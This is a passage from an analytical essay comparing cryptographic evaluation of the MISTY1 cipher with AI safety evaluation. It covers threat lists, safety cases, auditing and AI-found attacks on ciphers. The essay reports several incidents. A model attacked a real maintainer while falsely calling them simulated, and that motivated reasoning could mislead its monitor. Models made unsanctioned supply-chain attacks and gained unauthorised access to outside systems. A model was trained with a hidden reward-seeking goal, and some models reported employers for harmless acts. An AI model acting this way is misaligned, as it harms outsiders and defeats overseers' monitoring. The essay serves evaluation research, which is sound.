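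The model worked from a summary of its earlier progress, as agents often do in long tasks. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to it, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. After about four additions, most of its answers acknowledged that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

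A test made up of questions would therefore have given a false picture of Mythos 5. Five other models also attacked in situations where they answered that real people would be harmed. But this finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

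Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it cited a file in the project meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They describe this as "motivated reasoning", although they think the underlying drive was probably to finish the task.

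Such reasoning can also mislead monitors that read what a model writes while it works. Anthropic investigated a separate incident with Mythos 5 and found that its monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's false account of the situation made its actions look justified.

Anthropic's general tests of behaviour before release had rated Mythos 5 roughly level with an earlier model, Opus 4.8. They had also found that it sometimes acted recklessly to achieve a user's goals, so the broad type of problem was known. But a general rating can hide a large difference in one situation. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

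| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it stopped earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the rules |
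| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table have different causes. GPT-5.5 usually stopped because it ran into an obstacle, so it might attack if the task were easier or the model more capable. Opus 5.5 usually stopped because it concluded in its reasoning that the attack was wrong, which is more reassuring.

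However, the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased in its models over time and suggested that new training environments were responsible, but it could not identify a single root cause of the problem in Mythos 5.

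The 32% for OpenAI's Astra may instead overstate the danger in actual use. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included correct statements that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely because nothing seemed real. But Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling that person simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

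### When the named threat was the right one

In May 2025, Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out from its tests that the model could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its safety policy at the time required stronger safeguards for any model that could do this. Anthropic had been able to rule it out for earlier models.

One of its trials compared people who planned how to obtain a biological weapon with and without the model's help. According to Anthropic's safety report on the model, those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who could also use Opus 4 averaged 63%. The groups were small, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the increase was clear enough to worry Anthropic.

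Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters that block a narrow range of dangerous weapons-related content in conversations, and it strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights. It described these steps as a precaution, because it had not established that the model had reached the threshold.

Naming the threat in advance helped here, because Anthropic had a test ready and had already decided what it would have to do if the result was worrying. OpenAI had neither a test nor a planned response for sycophancy. Anthropic's case doesn't show that the filters prevented an attack, since nobody knows whether anyone would have carried one out with the model's help.

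Safeguards can still fail over time even when the threat was correctly named. Those that pass tests against fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that gets past even the best-defended systems. In October 2026 it reported a similar limit for biological models whose weights anyone can download. Removing dangerous material from their training data was an effective safeguard, but fine-tuning by someone determined to restore the missing abilities might undo it.

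Evaluators can also test for a failure by name once they have seen it. After the July incident, and before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, AISI tested whether the model would attack outsiders during a hacking exercise. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had learned about this behaviour two months earlier from an alarm on its own network, but this time it found the behaviour in a simulation, where nobody outside could be harmed.

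The flattering update, the insecure-code experiments and the July incident, like the broken ciphers, appear here because something went wrong or surprised the researchers, so these cases can't show how often evaluations miss something. Even in AISI's exercise, 112 of the 122 runs included no unsanctioned action against outsiders.

The published cases could also understate the problem, because unnoticed failures go unreported. AISI is now searching the records of its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have overlooked. OpenAI and AISI chose to publish detailed accounts of their own mistakes, but other organisations may have made similar ones without disclosing them.

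## How far does the comparison between ciphers and AI systems hold?

MISTY1's evaluators and AI evaluators both check a system against a list of threats, and readers then treat the result as a finding about the system's safety. This inference is valid only if the list includes every important threat.

Matsui claimed only that MISTY1 would resist two kinds of attack, so buyers had to assume it would resist others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar assumption explicit. It supports its conclusion that misaligned models pose a low risk with eight numbered claims, the seventh of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Critics can dispute this claim because it is stated openly, but it is hard to support with tests, since passing a test for one threat is no evidence that the list of threats is complete.

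### Where the comparison is strongest

Cipher designers and AI developers both work hardest on the properties they evaluate. Matsui chose S-boxes that were as good as possible on the two properties in his proof, and gave lower priority to algebraic degree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company has very strong biological safeguards because its trials of how much models help people with biology gave worrying results (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and a flattering version of GPT-4o reached the public.

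Concentrating on listed threats is sensible if they are the worst ones. It is harmful when improving a listed property makes an unlisted one worse. This happened with MISTY1, because S-boxes with the best possible resistance to linear attacks cannot have a high degree. It also happened with the image classifiers that became more resistant to one kind of change and less resistant to others.

The evidence for language models is weaker. Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment tests. If it has, the effect would be similar to the S-box trade-off, but nobody has proved such a trade-off for language models.

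### Is AI security where cryptography was in the 1990s?

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher now at Anthropic, has compared the standards of the two fields in several talks. Carlini (2019) credits the comparison to the computer scientist David Evans, and Carlini (2021) repeats it with the same round numbers:

| Field | Attacker's chance of success against a good defence | Chance at which the defence counts as broken |
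|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| Computer systems | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 | 2^0 |

Cryptographers worry when an attacker's tiny chance of success doubles, whereas machine learning researchers consider a defence good if it fails half the time and call it broken when the attack always works. Cryptographers would have considered every defence in the bottom row broken from the start.

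Carlini concluded, "We are crypto pre-Shannon". Before Claude Shannon gave cryptography a mathematical definition of secrecy in the 1940s, designers had no precise way to say what a cipher should achieve. Schneier was more hopeful. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), he compared machine-learning security to the cryptography of the 1990s, when attacks came easily and new defences soon failed, but he noted that "eventually the science settled down".

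MISTY1 dates from the 1990s, so it is a good guide to AI only if Schneier's comparison is right. By the 1990s, cryptographers agreed on what an attacker wanted and could do, so Matsui could state exactly what he had proved. If Carlini is right, AI evaluators lack the definitions that made such a proof possible.

For language models, Carlini's comparison fits better. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Carlini co-wrote, argues that security problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since researchers moved on from image classifiers. A wrong label is easy to recognise, but an attack on a language model succeeds if it produces a "harmful" answer, and "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but such judges are less reliable than people, and attackers may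 be able to fool them too.

The researchers also have no natural way to limit the attacker. Limiting changes to an image makes sense because a large enough change turns a cat into a dog, and then the label "dog" is correct. A language model should never give instructions for a chemical weapon, however someone phrases the request, so every possible text counts as a potential attack. Because there is no such limit for text, Rando and colleagues see little hope of a principled defence like the certificates for image classifiers.

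### What makes the AI case worse

MISTY1 stayed the same from 1997, when Matsui published it, to 2015, when Todo broke it, so all 18 years of analysis applied to the same cipher. AI companies, by contrast, often update their models without announcing it. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers then can't be sure which version they tested, or whether a weakness they found is still there.

The safeguards around a model can also differ from what its developer believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a blog post, highlights Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous material. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. This threat was on the company's list and had its own safeguard.

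Even the test conditions may not be what the evaluators think. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests, separate from the one at UK AISI, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had left out some transcripts, so Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

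Matsui's proof also relied on a false assumption, that MISTY1's subkeys are independent. But he stated the assumption, and anyone could check it against the published design. Outsiders could not check whether a test at Anthropic's partner was really offline.

Attacks on AI systems also take much less effort. Todo's attack needs most of the codebook, while getting past a chatbot's safeguards may need only an account and some time. Rando and colleagues write that most models still produce harmful answers under attack, although newer ones are harder to attack.

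Test results also don't limit what an attacker can do. Suppose a model passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests. The evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.3% of similar requests, because a model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. At 0.3%, a million such requests would still produce about 3,000 failures. An attacker will also look for requests that work rather than choose them at random. Matsui's limit of 2^-56, by contrast, applies even to the best differential an attacker could choose.

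Estimated rates are more useful when nobody is attacking the system. Most people who received flattering answers from GPT-4o had not tried to trick it. For these users, the average over ordinary conversations is the right measure, if the test questions resemble real ones.

Finally, cryptographers had more warning than AI evaluators have, because they could watch MISTY1's safety margin shrink over 16 years. Weaker AI models give some warning about stronger ones, but Anthropic says its risk assessment is limited partly because capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

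### What makes the cipher a poor guide

A cipher only follows its algorithm, so it cannot pursue a goal, and it gives the same output whether or not someone is testing it. Cryptography therefore offers little help with a model that misbehaves without an attacker, or that recognises a test and behaves better than usual.

The comparison can also be too pessimistic about AI. AI developers can fix mistakes much faster than cipher users can, as long as they control the model. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing the GPT-4o update within days. Replacing a cipher means changing the equipment at both ends of every connection, and an eavesdropper who has stored old messages can still decrypt them if someone later finds a practical attack. AI developers lose their advantage once they publish a model's weights, because they can't recall the copies.

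Ordinary software may be a better comparison for AI systems than ciphers are. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that the difficulties of machine learning are "in many ways not unique to ML". Other large programs also have code that is hard to interpret and bugs that appear unpredictably. People expect a web browser's maker to find and fix flaws quickly, but few expect a proof that the browser is secure. Carlini's table puts computer systems between cryptography and machine learning, which suggests that their level of security is also a more realistic target for machine learning.

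Some researchers argue that language models are easier to protect than image classifiers in one respect, because a chatbot only has to withhold certain information from everyone, while a classifier must label every picture correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is still hard to check that a model never reveals it.

### If the model can't do it, does the method matter?

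The main reply to worries about unnamed attacks is that some models are too weak to cause the harm. Specialists make this argument in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the system can't cause the harm. A control argument is that the system can cause the harm but safeguards prevent it from doing so. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but won't.

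A sound inability argument covers theft of the weights and every jailbreak, including those nobody has invented yet. In this respect, it is the closest equivalent in AI to Matsui's theorem.

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break the argument into six parts:

1. A red team, a group that looks for ways to cause harm, identifies strategies that users or the AI could follow if nothing restricted the system.
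2. The team designs simpler "proxy tasks", such that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after training on them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will stay incapable as it learns or people modify it during its use.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and the AI.

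The first and last parts still have the problem of relying on a list. The evaluator no longer needs to name every jailbreak, but still has to think of the ways someone could cause the harm. If the red team overlooks an easier route to a weapon, a model could fail every proxy task and still be dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) sketches a case that relies on a list of capability "red lines", and does not claim that the case would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

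The third and fourth parts depend on drawing out the model's full ability. A test can underestimate that ability if evaluators give the model poor tools or too little time, or if the model deliberately does badly. The result can also become too low after the test if someone connects the model to better tools.

Evaluators also need to distinguish inability from refusal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". But the example includes training that makes the system refuse forbidden requests in tested scenarios. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, so refusals can't support a claim about a system that people are free to modify.

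### Why the argument weakens

Balesni and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that developers were relying primarily on inability arguments. They describe how evaluators can estimate a model's chance of success at each task and combine these into an overall probability. That probability can rise quickly as the model improves at each task. If a harmful project has five independent steps and the model succeeds at each half the time, it completes the project about 3% of the time. At a 90% success rate per step, it completes the project 59% of the time.

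The argument weakened over about a year in Anthropic's reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 lacked the abilities needed for serious sabotage, but did not think this was enough by itself. They judged the risk very low. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 still included a claim headed "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment". By August, Anthropic was claiming only that its models were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and it had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

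METR had the same difficulty as an outside reviewer in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. The argument relied partly on a small survey about use of the model, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, because METR's own tests and other evidence showed that the model was not capable enough.

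A month later, METR gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR still thought it probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices in open-ended work. That judgement did not rule out harms that require much less ability, and in July Mythos 5 attacked real people during UK AISI's hacking exercise.

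In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe was low in July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

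Jurkovic and colleagues agree with Anthropic's conclusion but not with much of its argument. Their review is also limited as independent evidence, because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

If low risk depends mainly on weak models, evaluators have to reassess the risk whenever the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers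 again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The August risk report's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too high on them for the results to show how capable the models are. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it cannot cause a given harm, can still work for weaker models and very difficult harms, but developers of the most capable models will increasingly need other arguments.

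### The case for named lists

Lists of named threats are still useful to evaluators, because people can measure a named threat and compare the results. Cryptographers knew that MISTY1's margin was shrinking because they had a defined family of attacks and could count the rounds it reached, which they could not have done for "all possible attacks".

Rando and colleagues recommend narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work on AI security. Resistance to small changes in an image, for example, was necessary but not sufficient for a secure classifier, and it let researchers compare their methods. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't solve problems like this, there is little hope of solving the broader ones. They also see value in demonstrating attacks on loosely defined problems when the potential harm is clear and immediate.

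Lists also make rules enforceable. A regulator can check whether a company ran its hacking tests and what it did about the results, but can't check a general promise to be safe. Cotra thinks that reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level will probably require technical standards enforced across the industry. Companies' claims about this risk are too vague to verify or disprove, so more specific claims would be progress even if they left something out.

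Work on a named threat can also prevent harm. Amodei reports that Anthropic has blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

However, naming a threat does not guarantee a good test for it. In 2024 a leading security conference accepted a paper on defending image classifiers against adversarial examples, probably the best-studied problem in the field. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, found that the published result was wrong because of a bug in the researchers' test code. Changing one line reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack to 0%.

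### What evidence would settle these disagreements?

The disagreement over whether to trust lists of threats is partly about how often serious failures fall outside them. Case studies can't show this, but someone with a complete record of incidents and near misses could find out by comparing each one with the list the developer was using at the time. If nearly all the serious cases involved listed threats, improving the tests would matter more than lengthening the lists.

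Experiments could test whether defending against listed threats makes unlisted ones worse. Researchers could give copies of one language model different amounts of safety training against a few harms, then test them all on harms left out of the training. The image studies did this with changes to pictures. If the copies with more safety training consistently did worse on the untrained harms, that would show that the MISTY1 trade-off has a counterpart in language models.

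To judge an argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm, it is important to know how often evaluators underestimate models. Evaluators could publish an upper limit on what a model can do, and a year later a separate team with more time and newer tools could try to get the model past that limit. If such teams rarely succeeded, findings of inability would deserve more trust than they get now. If they often succeeded, that would show that the findings mostly reflect how hard the first team tried.

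The disagreement between Carlini and Schneier will take longer to resolve. Schneier's view would gain support if independent evaluators could agree on which answers are harmful, and if some defences survived several years of determined attacks. Evaluators could also measure how many hours and how much money skilled people need to get past the safeguards of each new version of a model. A steady rise in these figures would be good evidence that AI security is maturing as cryptography did.

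## How can an evaluation allow for attacks that nobody has named?

Evaluators cannot test a system against an attack that nobody has thought of. They can test a safeguard against attacks its developer did not prepare for, search for attacks without a fixed list, estimate how much the search missed, and limit the harm if an unknown attack succeeds. These methods address different kinds of missed attack. The attacks that AI models found on published cryptographic schemes in 2026 give some idea of how well each method works.

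### Holding some attacks back

In held-out testing, a developer builds a safeguard using some attack families and tests it on others. ImageNet-UA did this for image classifiers. For a language model, the developer might collect ten families of jailbreak, build ten versions of the safeguard, each with a different family left out, and test each version on the family it left out. The results estimate how well the safeguard will do against the next family to appear.

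Peng and colleagues tried something similar in *Rapid Response* (2024). They took one example of each jailbreaking strategy and generated more from it to train several defences. The best defence, a filter on users' messages, cut successful attacks by a factor of more than 240 when the new attacks were of the same type as the examples, and by a factor of more than 15 when they differed more. A completely new family of attacks could succeed more often still.

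The number of attack families matters more than the number of test prompts. Ten families with 1,000 prompts each give only ten examples of whether the safeguard works against a new family. Even if it stopped all ten, up to 26% of new families could get through, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes that future families resemble the known ones.

A held-out test, with higher-order differential attacks as the held-out family, could have given an early warning about MISTY1. When one of these attacks reached five rounds of the version without FL functions in 1999, evaluators recorded that it fell three rounds short of the full eight. They could also have read it as a sign that protection against the two attacks in Matsui's proof carried over poorly to other attacks.

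An attack family is no longer held out once a developer uses the test results to improve the safeguard. Another problem is that a language model may have read about an attack during training. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *CryptanalysisBench*, when they asked five models to break published cryptographic schemes. They read the models' working to separate remembered attacks from those the models had worked out. In many cases a model had found a different weakness from the published one, or a variant of the known attack.

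Evaluators can hold back a family of attacks only if someone already knows about it. The method therefore suits known attacks that a developer might underestimate. It would not have revealed the effect of training on insecure code before anyone had discovered it.

### Searching without a list

In an open-ended search, people or programs look for anything wrong with a system. Researchers can measure how well such searches work by planting a flaw and checking whether they find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to secretly seek high scores from the automated scoring models used in training, including by exploiting their faults. One supposed fault was that they scored recipes higher for containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong.

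Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three of them, which could examine the model's internal workings and training data, found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. One failure doesn't prove that limited access was the cause, but it should worry outside auditors who have no more access than that team had.

Anthropic then gave the same problem to an automated investigator built from a language model. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a single run found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many runs raised the rate to 42%. Another agent, which held many conversations and followed up on the unusual ones, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

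Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, applies the idea to ordinary models. A person describes a situation, one model acts as the user and supplies the results of any tools, and another scores the conversation for worrying behaviour. Anthropic first tested 14 models on 111 such situations. Some models tried to report their employer for misconduct even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Few people would have listed this behaviour as a threat. But Petri needs a list of situations and a list of things to score, so it mainly explores possibilities close to those people have already imagined.

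Public bounties bring in ideas that the developer's own staff lack. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single method to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. 183 people tried for an estimated 3,000 hours in total, and none succeeded. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a revised version that refused fewer harmless requests. This time 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total, and four got through all eight stages. A bounty can uncover a method that nobody has named, but only for the harms specified in its rules, so a report that the model flattered its users could not have won this prize.

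The drawback of planted flaws is that someone had to think of them. Cryptographic schemes are a source of real flaws. Fluri and colleagues collected 191 schemes, most from competitions run by the US standards agency NIST. They gave each model a scheme's source code and asked for a program that breaks it, for example by finding the key. A second program then checked the attack against fresh secrets.

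Of the 49 schemes with known practical breaks, the models broke between 32 and 42, or 65% to 86%. Of the 142 with no known practical break, they broke between 6 and 12 at full strength. Only the first result is a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the 142 can be broken. An audit of a real AI model has the same problem. If the auditors find two serious faults, nobody knows how many others, if any, they missed.

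A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on published attacks on AES. The model first reported that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher in existence. After a researcher told it to look for new ideas, it found a faster attack on a shortened version of the cipher within days. In a parallel project, one copy of the model rejected an idea as infeasible, and a second copy used it in a successful attack. An evaluator who reports a failed search should therefore say how long it ran, how many times it started from scratch, and whether anyone told the searchers to keep looking after their first negative answer.

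### Estimating what the search missed

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate the unseen during their codebreaking in the Second World War. Suppose evaluators have made N findings and sorted them into families, and f1 of those families contain only one finding. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding belongs to a new family is

f1 / N

If 12 of 240 findings belong to families seen only once, the estimated chance that the next finding belongs to a new family is 12/240, or 5%.

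We can see why this works by setting aside each of the 240 findings in turn and comparing it with the other 239. A finding looks new only if no other finding belongs to its family, which is true of 12 of the 240. The estimate assumes that the next finding will come from the same process as the earlier ones, so it is as likely to look new as one picked at random from the 240.

The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluators divide attacks into families. If they treat every unusual wording of a jailbreak as its own family, f1 grows and the estimate rises. The estimate measures only how often new families appear, not how serious they are, so the one new family expected in the next twenty findings could be trivial or the worst failure yet.

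Marcel Böhme brought this approach to software testing in *STADS* (2018). He applied it to fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to try to make it fail. Böhme treats each new kind of program behaviour like a new species in a biologist's survey. When new kinds of behaviour become rare enough, the tester has a reason to stop.

Many modern fuzzers learn from what they find, so their chance of reaching a particular bug rises as they improve. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) shows that this makes the standard estimates of residual risk far too low. A tester who relies on them may stop orders of magnitude too early. The paper also gives corrected estimates for these fuzzers.

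Nobody could have corrected for the 2015 attack on MISTY1, in which Todo's division property replaced the old search for integral characteristics with a better one. A Good-Turing estimate based on the characteristics known before then would have described the old search quite accurately, but such estimates don't account for the arrival of a better method.

The tools that grew out of Todo's work had gaps too. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis*, trained neural networks to recognise integral patterns in SKINNY, a more recent block cipher. With the same amount of varying input, the networks found patterns that existing search programs had missed. The researchers used this result to improve the search program, which then found an 11-round pattern in SKINNY-64-64 that needed 2^60 plaintexts instead of the previous 2^63. A shorter pattern that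 came directly from the networks extended the best integral attack from 14 of the cipher's 32 rounds to 15. The training data was limited to features related to integral properties, so the networks could improve integral attacks but were unlikely to find another kind.

Meta met a similar problem when it used AI models to test AEGIS-128L, a fast encryption algorithm. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *Meta用AI测试AEGIS-128L加密算法* that changing where the input varied clearly affected the attack, but automated tools with their usual settings gave the same result each time. Meta asked whether some published security assessments reflect the strength of the algorithm or the limits of the tools.

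AI red teams seem to have made little use of Good-Turing estimates. A related method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the worst results in a small test to predict the worst results from up to a thousand times as many queries. It can show that a behaviour too rare to appear in testing will probably appear after release, but evaluators must choose the behaviour first.

Red teams would also have to check whether their search is too narrow. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find faults in eight published cryptographic constructions, and two kinds of failure kept recurring. Such repeats would lower a Good-Turing estimate and make the search look nearly complete. But all the findings came from one workflow, which may be especially good at finding those two kinds.

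Comparing separate searches helps estimate how many faults remain unfound. If one team finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, then the second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are about 30, and the teams have missed five. This estimate is reliable only if the teams work in different ways. Two models in Fluri and colleagues' tests, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, independently found the same attack on an encryption scheme called SpoC. Anthropic made both models, so their agreement is weak evidence that little else remains to be found. A second team with different tools and training would be more useful than a second run of the same model.

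### Keeping a record of doubts

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason why a safety case might be wrong. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to look for defeaters deliberately and record how they answered each one. For example, a developer might claim that a chatbot won't give serious help with a chemical weapon, and support the claim with 500 hours of failed attempts to make it do so. Possible defeaters are that somebody else has succeeded, that the testers' logs are incomplete, or that the testers were less skilled than a real attacker. If the testers were less skilled, the evidence could still be accurate, but it would support the claim less strongly.

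A doubt that the developer can't answer stays open in the safety case, and whoever approves the system has to decide whether to accept it. This is useful for dangers that people know about but haven't measured. NESSIE's evaluators expected MISTY1's FL functions to add protection, but that protection was unmeasured. In a safety case, the doubt about it would have been an open defeater. The evaluators could have set a condition for reviewing it, such as an attack on seven rounds, which Tsunoo and colleagues' attack would have met several years before Todo's.

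Mathematical proofs need defeaters too, and the first is that the proof may be wrong. Fluri and colleagues report that Mythos 5 found an attack on KINDI, a proposed encryption scheme, and that the attack exposed an error in the scheme's published security proof. The cryptographer JP Aumasson asked language models to look for mistakes in the proofs of papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading conference. Aumasson (2026) reports in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the models found problems in most of the proofs, although a result can be true even if its proof is faulty.

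The failures Naskrecki describes were all in what was built on the underlying assumption, rather than in the assumption itself. One of the eight constructions was a commitment scheme, which should let people fix a message in advance without revealing it and stop them from changing it later. In this scheme, the same commitment could pass for any message, even though the hard mathematical problem underneath had not been broken. Three other constructions survived, but with narrower guarantees than a casual reader would assume. For MISTY1, a written warning that "provably secure" might not mean "secure" would have helped buyers more than another check of the arithmetic.

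The method depends on the developer's honesty, and a developer that wants approval has little reason to write down doubts that would prevent it. But a defeater can be much vaguer than a named threat. A developer can record that "nobody has quantified this protection" even if nobody knows what attack might exploit the gap.

### What AI found in published schemes in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third round of a NIST competition. Claude Mythos Preview found and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

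Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's effective key size in half. Aumasson more cautiously estimates that the security of HAWK-512 falls from a target of 128 bits to at most 108, and perhaps to 81. Either way, the attack is practical only against HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for researchers.

The Chinese AI company MiniMax published further attacks in November. Its internal model produced the first practical collisions (pairs of inputs with the same output) for the hash function Waterfall-256. It also found more than a dozen unreported programming errors in the reference code of other schemes. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) notes that the targets were research designs, former competition entries and public challenges, and that the work does not demonstrate attacks on standards such as AES, RSA or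 SHA-256.

In December, Meta reported that its models had extended a statistical test of weakened AEGIS-128L from two rounds to four. The new test needs 65,536 encryptions, while the earlier one needed the entire set of permitted inputs, according to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026). The test also requires the attacker to choose a value that real systems don't let attackers control.

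| Target | Best earlier result | Result found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, full scheme | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Impractical attack | Still impractical, but 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of plaintexts, 2^86 steps | Fewer than 2^30 plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2^70 pairs of plaintexts, 2^90 decryptions | Practical |
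| AEGIS-128L | 2 of 10 rounds | 4 of 10 rounds |
| SpoC, full scheme | No practical attack known | Recovers the whole 128-bit key |
| Waterfall-256, full hash function | Theoretical attack | Collisions in 0.045 seconds |

None of these results concerns MISTY1 or breaks a widely used cipher. The full schemes they broke were proposals or rejected candidates, which usually get much less attention than the winners.

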